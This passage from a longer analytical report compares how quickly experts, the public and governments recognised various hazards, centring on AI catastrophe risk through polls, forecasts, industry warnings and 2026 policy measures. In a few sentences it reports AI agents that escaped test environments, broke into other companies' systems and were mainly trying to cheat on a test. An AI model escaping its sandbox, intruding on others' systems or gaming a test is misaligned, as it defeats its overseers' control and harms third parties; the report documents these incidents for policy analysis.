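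AI systems now make such forecasts too, and can revise them daily. On 10 September the institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the experts'. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July, which is a reason to take the forecasts seriously. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and found a median of 10%, with far less variation than among human experts. The models were probably repeating material from their training, including the published surveys.

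In November, several prominent safety researchers became much more alarmed within weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of either a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government within six months. Even in his own circle, it was unusual to think an overthrow could come that soon, and most people thought such extreme dangers were more likely a few years away than a few months. Some sceptics also became somewhat more worried.

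The main cause was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, another leading AI company, and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. This is direct evidence for the rapid-progress scenario in which the LEAP experts' estimate doubles. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the evidence is, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help its competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was among the most alarmed, agreed with a sceptic of the report that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

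## How the public and governments responded to AI danger, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, nearly half of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI might end the human race. In a survey later that year, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%. Many people were already worried before experts agreed about the danger. Over the next three years, public worry hardly grew, and few people treated the danger as a political issue until insiders at the AI companies raised the alarm in September 2026.

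### Three years of nearly constant worry

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. YouGov has repeated the question several times since.

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
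| December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

MarketingProfs reported the December 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) reported the June 2025 figure, along with 37% for March 2025. The smaller surveys have margins of error of about four points, so a difference between two of them means little unless it exceeds five or six points. By that standard, the 2024 dip and the recovery were probably real, while the one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 is negligible. Worry about extinction fell while AI was improving quickly, perhaps because the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off.

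The question measures concern, which depends on both how likely people think an event is and how bad it would be. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction can sensibly be very concerned. The question was also the last of three in 2023 but is number 30 in the results that YouGov (2026) published. It now follows questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and other dangers of AI, which may have made people more inclined to say they were worried.

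Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

These totals stayed steady while opinion in the two parties moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Nearly all the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose 18 points, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell 14. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026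 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Both groups had seen the same AI systems improve, so what they learned about the technology does not easily explain why their views diverged. President Trump, who returned to office in 2025, backed fast development, and many people probably formed their views by following or opposing him. The scientists who argued over what killed the dinosaurs also interpreted the same findings differently, depending on which hypothesis they had already chosen.

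### Expecting extinction and voting on other things

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

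That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought AI would probably kill everyone and ranked it among their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% ranked it that highly. Given the rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to call AI a leading issue.

Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. The poll offers some support for his view, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already use AI the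 most.

Another possibility is that many people have no firm belief about extinction. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% picked robots or AI, and 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. People who are asked only about AI may agree that it is frightening, then forget about it when they have to compare it with something else.

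### July to September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies issued the year's first large public warning from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They thought the world might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the technical or political tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but not yet to use them.

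The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. As with the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life, the list does not show how many colleagues declined to sign. Some of the personal comments are more revealing. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, gave an example of predictable updating when she wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months for years, "no matter how often I update my predictions".

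In the same month, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which neither company had noticed at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The break-in was a triggering incident in the strict sense, because researchers had long described the danger of a system that escapes control. But people inside the industry set off the largest wave of public alarm two months later.

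In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, saying AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, he wanted independent auditors to examine the companies' safety standards and countries to agree on common rules for developing AI. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also thought it was time to control the pace.

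In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown. The statement he signed in July gives two reasons that could explain why he changed his mind. The first is that AI companies now thought they might soon automate their own research, which would leave people less time to find and correct mistakes. The second is that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone, so Anthropic's restraint would not be enough without outside auditors and international rules. An OpenAI employee who signed the same statement pointed out that in four years AI had gone from understanding language to superhuman software engineering and new mathematics.

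People can change policy in this way without changing their estimate of the risk. A slowdown has drawbacks whenever it happens, and the extra time is probably most useful just before AI systems become dangerous. Someone could have expected all this in 2023 and still thought it was too early to slow down. But anyone who expected to want a slowdown in 2026 had good reason to start developing ways to carry one out in 2023.

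### The polls of September

The research firm Public First began polling for Politico within a day of Amodei's essay. From 13 to 15 September it questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents chose between pausing AI development, because AI was already good enough and stopping would reduce the risks, and continuing it for the sake of large benefits. Between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, according to Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian outlet. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* adds that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others if that meant developing AI more safely.

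Public First also asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The 2,064 Americans answered as follows.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very low | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| Don't know | 15% |

The top three rows add up to the 63% that made headlines. The list had no option between "moderate" and "very low", so someone who put the chance at 5%, as the median researcher did in 2023, could reasonably have chosen either. The 17% who thought destruction almost certain are easier to interpret, and they rated the danger far higher than most specialists did. Across the six countries, an average of 12% gave that answer.

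When other pollsters offered a milder option than a pause, more people chose it. CBS News interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Support for a halt was 48% in the Public First poll, which had no middle option. The most useful figure for a politician is probably the 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents who would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

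### Attention rose more than belief

Researchers can tell whether the alarm changed people's minds only if they asked the same question, in the same words, before and after it. Our World in Data notes that such questions are scarce because most surveys of opinion about AI are conducted only once.

The few polls that exist show little change. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August. That was the highest figure since Ipsos first asked in March, but the three-point rise is within the sampling error for two polls of that size. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Neither question was about extinction.

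Comparing different pollsters' questions is less reliable, but it does not show a surge either. In May 2026, 71% of respondents told YouGov and *The Economist* that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, after the warnings, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought so (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). The wording and methods differed, so these figures do not establish a fall. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, close to Public First's 63% more than three years later. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* put concern in 2023 at 70% of Trump's voters and 60% of Biden's. In the 2026 poll, the figures were nearly reversed, with 61% of Republicans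 and 70% of Democrats seeing at least a moderate risk.

Some apparent trends come from changes in what pollsters asked. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that two worries about AI entered an annual list of Americans' greatest fears in 2026. That was the first year the researchers included AI among the possible answers.

The best evidence that belief changed comes from liberals, whose concern about extinction rose 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and moderates' views did not change, that would add four or five points to the national figure. But Pew, asking a broader question, had found nearly the same rise among liberal Democrats by June, before the July statement and the break-in, so most of the change among liberals probably came before those events. However, YouGov's *Many Americans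 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a recent increase in concern, and reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in late September.

In June, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. By 20 September, 69% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. The two questions aren't comparable, since people can follow a story without voting on it, but it is unusual for most of a country to follow a dispute about how fast a technology should be developed. Many people were already worried about AI, and the September warnings seem to have brought that worry into the news.

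### The case against the alarm

Opponents of a slowdown have good arguments, the first being that China would gain an advantage. Trump made this argument and said he saw no threat in AI. Nearly half of those who voted for him in 2024 thought the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. The employees who signed the July statement accepted part of the argument. They agreed that no country could safely slow down alone, but unlike Trump they thought an international agreement was worth pursuing. Competition with China is a strong reason for the United States not to pause alone, but it is little reason to oppose research into how countries could check that others had paused too.

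A slowdown would also delay any benefits from AI. Three to four people in ten, depending on the country, told Public First they wanted development to continue for that reason. The European Union has almost no companies at the leading edge and had spent much of the previous year trying to catch up, so caution may put it further behind.

Sceptics can fairly object that the September events provided little new information about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work at the leading companies and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of resigning in protest even if the danger is small. About two such resignations a year would be normal, so one more should hardly change anybody's estimate of the danger. The July break-in was better evidence because it concerned the behaviour of AI systems. But the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test, and a system that does that is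 still very different from one that kills people.

Some of the warnings came from AI companies, which may have had commercial reasons for giving them. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and common rules would hold back a company's competitors too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs in 1986 partly for commercial reasons, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, but it is a reason to want evidence from outside the companies.

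Finally, many people who worry about AI worry more about people misusing it than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves. A government could respond to most of the public's fear by policing fraud, weapons and surveillance, without doing anything about systems that escape control.

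### What governments did

Governments took both binding and voluntary measures in 2026, and not all of them made the rules stricter.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June | US order inviting companies to give the government early access to top models | Voluntary |
| 12 June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models | Binding, until 1 July |
| 27 July | EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI | Loosens a binding law |
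| 2 August | European Commission gains powers over general-purpose models | Binding |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary |
| 3 December | Six companies agree to deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |

The June order gave the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, if the companies agreed, and disclaimed any intention to require licences. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The episode showed at least that the government could take a model off the market without a new law. The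 summer's warnings cannot have caused these interventions, because they came afterwards.

Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence 17 days after Amodei's essay, although Trump had just said he saw no threat. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments resemble what Amodei had asked for, but no statute requires the companies to keep them.

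Congress has apparently passed no binding limits on advanced AI. In September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, also called for federal action. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November. The Democrats then won both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that this made strong legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. In a May poll, two-thirds of Americans had said that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people used AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government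 will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

The European Union had already adopted a law, the AI Act, in 2024. By the end of that year a bare majority of AI researchers had accepted the danger, if acceptance means putting the risk at 10% or more. The lag between their acceptance and the law's adoption is therefore roughly zero, or slightly negative, as it was for the ozone layer. But the adoption date makes the EU's response look faster than it was, because the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, some 20 months after the researchers were surveyed. It can now evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A week before enforcement began, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027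 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, supported the calls for caution in her annual speech in September and invited the leading companies to discuss how the EU could help. But on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, starting as early as that month, after both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the Commission could fine a company for the model it sells but not for what the model did before release.

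## What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The European Union adopted its AI Act at about the time a bare majority of AI researchers accepted the danger. Britain first banned some varieties of asbestos 22 years after doctors accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. In the table below, "disputed" marks a date that depends on a contested choice, and "open" marks an event that has not happened yet.

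| Hazard | Early warning | Most experts accept it | First binding measure | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1930 | British dust rules, 1931 | 32 years | 1 year |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | 1960 | 1964 | First British ban, 1986 | 4 years | 22 years |
| Front sleeping | 1944 (disputed) | 1991 | None (public campaign, 1991) | 47 years (disputed) | Under 1 year, to the campaign |
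| Asteroid impact | 1980 | 1994 (disputed) | None (NASA search goal, 1998) | 14 years (disputed) | 4 years, to the goal |
| Nuclear winter | 1982 | 1984–86 for the mechanism, open for its size | None | 2–4 years, or open | Open after 40 years |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 | 1976 or 1988 (disputed) | US aerosol ban, 1978 | 2 or 14 years | 2 or −10 years |
| Mirror life | 1992 (disputed) | 2024 (disputed) | US funding rule, 2026 | 32 years, or 3 from the first serious review | Under 2 years |
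| AI catastrophe | No agreed date | End of 2024 at a 10% threshold, open at 25% | EU AI Act, 2024 | Open | About zero (disputed) |

Quick recognition did not lead to a quick response. The long wait for asbestosis came before doctors agreed, while for mesothelioma it came afterwards. Part of this contrast may come from how acceptance is dated, because a later date lengthens the wait before acceptance and shortens the wait after it by the same amount. Dating expert acceptance of the ozone danger to 1988 instead of 1976, for example, adds twelve years to the first wait and takes twelve from the second. The total time from warning to measure does not depend on the acceptance date. It was four years for CFCs, 26 for mesothelioma and 33 for asbestosis.

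Eight hazards are too few to show which causes matter most, since seven possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. In *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, the philosopher David Hull argued that a case study can in principle refute a general claim about science but cannot confirm one. He added that even refutations rarely succeed in practice, because critics can always object to how the case was constructed. A counterexample among these eight hazards shows only that a cause is not always necessary or not always enough.

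### What made experts accept a hazard

Evidence settles a dispute quickly only if the two sides agree on what it means. Direct measurements from aircraft flights in 1987 ended the argument over the Antarctic ozone hole within months. Geologists also had a direct measurement, of iridium in the clay at Gubbio, but they argued about the impact for another 14 years. Some supporters of a volcanic cause did not accept that shocked quartz meant an impact. The mirror-life researchers changed their minds without any new measurement.

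A long delay between exposure and harm can hide a cause, as it did for decades with asbestos and lung cancer, but delay alone doesn't explain why experts accept some dangers slowly. Doctors took even longer to recognise that a baby's sleeping position could kill it, though these deaths happen within hours of the baby going to bed. Mesothelioma takes decades to appear, yet most experts accepted its cause in four years.

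How much the victims stand out may matter more than how long they take to fall ill. In a town of 10,000 people, any doctor would notice ten extra cases of a disease that normally strikes one person in a million. Ten extra cases of a disease that normally strikes one in twenty would be hard to notice, because the town would normally have about 500 cases, and chance alone commonly moves that number by 20 or so in either direction. Mesothelioma was like the rare disease. Lung cancer in the age of cigarettes was closer to the common one, so finding the extra cases required counting them all and comparing the total with that of a similar group of people.

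Warnings from inside the field were influential with mirror life, but being an insider did not help everyone. Abramson, who warned about front sleeping in 1944, was a pathologist, and Lucy Deane published her warning about asbestos as a government factory inspector. Other people didn't follow up these warnings, though hardly anyone refuted them or called Abramson and Deane outsiders.

Slow recognition therefore seems to take two forms. With asbestosis and front sleeping, almost nobody was investigating, and experts accepted the danger within about four years of the start of a competent study. With the dinosaur extinction and nuclear winter, many people were investigating, but they disagreed about what the evidence meant or could not measure a crucial quantity. Funding research is a good remedy for neglect, but it does much less to resolve a dispute unless the two sides first agree on a test.

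### What made governments act

The discovery of the ozone hole is the best example of an incident that triggered action. Mirror life had no such incident, but the US government still cut off funding for it, although in a policy written mainly for other reasons.

Triggering incidents are also much easier to identify afterwards. Historians would probably call the asbestos deaths reported in Britain and France in 1906 a triggering incident if either government had responded. People also credit incidents with changes that had already begun. For example, they often say that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped the building of nuclear power stations in the United States. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975 electricity companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine, largely because of high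 borrowing costs and weaker demand.

Who pays for action is a better guide to the response lag. *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies, names powerful vested interests and the short horizons of politics and finance among the main barriers to timely action. The contrast between asbestos after 1964 and front sleeping fits this well. The 1931 dust rules are a partial exception because they made factories pay for ventilation, though they didn't apply to most users of asbestos. Nuclear winter fits only if a government's attachment to its war plans counts as a cost. But a definition that broad covers almost anything that makes a government reluctant, so it explains very little.

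Available substitutes help explain the early American ban on CFCs in spray cans, but Britain kept allowing asbestos long after most of its uses had a substitute. The European Environment Agency argues that near-monopolies in asbestos, CFCs and leaded petrol held substitutes back, because the products' market prices left out the harm they did. The treaty on CFCs came before there was a replacement for them in refrigerators, so a government that waits for a finished substitute may be waiting for something that won't be developed until it regulates.

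An existing warning network helped with asteroid 2024 YR4 because it had agreed in advance when to notify governments. An institution is much less useful without such a rule. Britain already had factory inspectors in 1898, but nobody had decided how much evidence would require their department to act, so the department could keep concluding that it did not have quite enough.

### Do older scientists hold a field back?

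The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If that is generally true, a 30-year delay in accepting a new risk is normal, and better evidence will not shorten it much.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea in 1978 by tracing the written opinions of 78 scientists on Darwin's theory of evolution from 1859, when he published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. Age made no difference to how fast the majority accepted evolution, but the few who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence on acceptance.

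In the case of plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on moving plates, older scientists were the first to accept that continents move. Peter Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and found that those who had adopted the idea by 1963, when it was still disreputable, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Young scientists became quicker to accept it only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that older scholars could more safely hold an unorthodox opinion because their jobs were more secure. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years, much less than the length of a scientific career.

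The best evidence for Planck's view concerns who enters a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small fields around the scientists' recent work, and compared these with 31,142 similar fields whose leading figure was still alive.

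After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, and other researchers published 8.6% more. Within five years, the other researchers had made up the whole loss. Their increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations. These papers mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, so few could have blocked rivals that way. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a living authority.

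The study shows that a prominent scientist can keep other approaches out of a field. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or refusing to, so it is different from rejecting good evidence. Azoulay and colleagues write that tests have given little support to the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly, and they warn against applying their results outside the life sciences.

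A newer analysis of 12.5 million researchers found that younger ones more often publish work that displaces older ideas, while older ones combine familiar ideas in new ways (Steimer 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). James Evans, who took part in the analysis, says that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas. The same caution applies here, because the analysis mainly measures what scientists cite and publish, and a person can accept a hazard without writing about it.

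The replacement of older experts by younger ones explains little of the difference in speed between the cases in the table. The mirror-life researchers changed their own minds, some of them within months. British experts on cot death changed theirs between 1987 and 1991, far too quickly for one generation to replace another. Doctors took 32 years to accept asbestosis, long enough for a generation to retire, but the change came with a single survey of workers. Replacement may explain more of the dispute over the dinosaurs' extinction, which lasted about 30 years, but the polls of specialists do not show how many changed their minds and how many retired. Azoulay's result may also help to explain why doctors neglected the danger of front sleeping, if they were unwilling to contradict the famous writers on baby care, though I know of no direct test.

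### When opinion changes suddenly

Public opinion sometimes turns within weeks, and two well-known theories explain how this can happen without new evidence. The economist Timur Kuran developed one of them from the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which surprised almost everyone. He argued that people often hide an unpopular opinion until enough others have voiced it, and that the number they wait for varies from person to person.

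Suppose ten researchers all privately fear some technology. One will speak out regardless, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher waits for two people instead of one, the first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent. The two groups have the same beliefs and differ only in how readily one person speaks, so an outsider could hardly predict in which group everyone will speak.

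Kuran's account is hard to test after the event, though easy to apply, because someone who has changed his mind looks just like someone who has stopped hiding what he thought. Only private answers collected beforehand can distinguish the two. Such answers exist for AI. When surveyed 21 months before the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, about half of the researchers already put the risk at 10% or more. This fits Kuran's theory fairly well for the field as a whole, but less well for Dario Amodei, because the reasons for a slowdown had grown stronger since 2023.

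The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that government policy changes little for long periods and then changes suddenly. Normally a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs an issue, and outsiders accept its description of the problem. Legislators and journalists can attend to only a few subjects at once, so nobody challenges the arrangement. When an issue does get their attention, new committees, courts and agencies take it up, often with a different description of the problem, and policy can change more in a year than in the previous twenty.

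The ozone talks of 1985 to 1987 match this pattern. AI matches it only in part, because the main binding measures came before the September surge of attention and the White House accord that followed the surge was voluntary. Governments can evidently legislate on a subject that most voters are ignoring.

In both theories, opinion or policy can turn just as sharply over a danger that does not exist.

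### Warnings that proved wrong

Most of the best-documented early warnings are famous because they were right, which is a serious problem for anyone drawing lessons from them. Suppose that scientists propose 100 hazards and ten are real. A history of only those ten would make a reader who believed every warning look right every time, even though she would be wrong about 90 of the 100. It would also make every doubter look slow, including those whose doubts were reasonable. Nuclear winter, mirror life and AI partly avoid this problem because nobody yet knows how accurate those warnings are, but they too are still under discussion only because experts did not dismiss them early.

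The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) to its second collection of case studies acknowledges that the first had no false alarms, since all 14 of its cases were missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the second collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called false alarms.

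A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this test. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms on which no regulator had acted and cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

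| Genuine false alarm | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight | Had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 against a crop disease that did far less damage than expected |
| Swine flu | Began to vaccinate the whole population in 1976 |
| Saccharin | Required a cancer warning on the sweetener from 1977 |
| Food irradiation | Withheld new approvals for about 20 years |

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the journal article on which the review rests uses criteria that can label a risk "real" when nobody has shown any harm. This can happen, for example, when regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions are treated as true values, or doubtful statistical associations as causes. He thought this could explain why the search found so few false alarms.

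The count of four is best read as a minimum. If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted on all of those, it would rise to about 18. The definition also leaves out false alarms that changed behaviour without changing the law, which should be included when measuring how fast the public accepts a warning. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but no regulator restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner do not count the case. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding in 2004.

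Even a correct count of four would not support the review's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because false alarms are rare when regulators wait for strong evidence. A regulator who acts only on hazards that are 95% likely to be real will be wrong one time in 20, while one who acts on hazards that are 50% likely to be real will be wrong half the time. The European Environment Agency accepts that acting on weaker evidence would produce more false alarms and thinks it would still be worthwhile. That may well be right, but the record of regulators who mostly waited can't show how many more false alarms there would be.

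### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Specialists were also alarmed because no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and because two popular theories about the timing of epidemics predicted one in the next year or so. On 24 March, after a panel of leading experts voted unanimously in favour, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans.

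Evidence that the virus might not be dangerous arrived early. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a monkey study also suggested a mild disease. The officials in charge knew of the British result but went ahead with the vaccination programme. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It had learned of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put the direct federal cost at over $100 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

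Experts and government moved from the first cases to a national programme in about two months, faster than for any other hazard in the table. They had a visible incident, a virus they could identify in the laboratory, warnings from leading specialists, an agency responsible for the problem and a remedy they knew how to make. The programme's cost also looked small beside the $3.9 billion that the 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the country. These conditions speed up the response to false warnings as well as true ones, so a fast response is not evidence that the danger is real.

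Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, which would have avoided nearly all the harm in 1976. The director of the government's disease-control centre and a few colleagues reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They remembered that in 1957 a pandemic had arrived earlier than expected, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

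## When to act if recognition takes years

The officials who decided against storing the vaccine in 1976 were worried about a condition that applies to every danger with a deadline. A response works only if

recognition + decision + implementation < time until the danger arrives

Recognition is the time experts still need to accept the danger. Decision is the time governments then take to adopt a measure, and implementation is the time the measure takes to work.

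The recognition lag and the response lag together end at the first binding measure, so their total leaves out implementation, which can take years. For example, developed countries did not have to phase out CFCs until nine years after the ozone treaty.

### The sum for AI

A response to AI that began in December 2026 and moved at the pace of the ozone treaty would produce a treaty in 2039. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was a 25% chance of it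 happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The chance that AGI arrives before a response finishes in 2039 is therefore about 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. A response that started in 2037 would finish in 2050, and the chance would be 40%. Waiting those 11 years adds 20 percentage points, or nearly two points a year. (Multiplying medians gives only a rough answer.)

The table applies the pace of some earlier responses to one that begins in December 2026.

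| Earlier response | Time taken | Finishing date at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, from the first cases to 40 million vaccinations | 11 months | 2027 |
| CFCs, from the early warning to the US aerosol ban | 4 years | 2030 |
| Mirror life, from the first serious review to the US funding rule | 4 years 5 months | 2031 |
| CFCs, from the early warning to the treaty | 13 years | 2039 |
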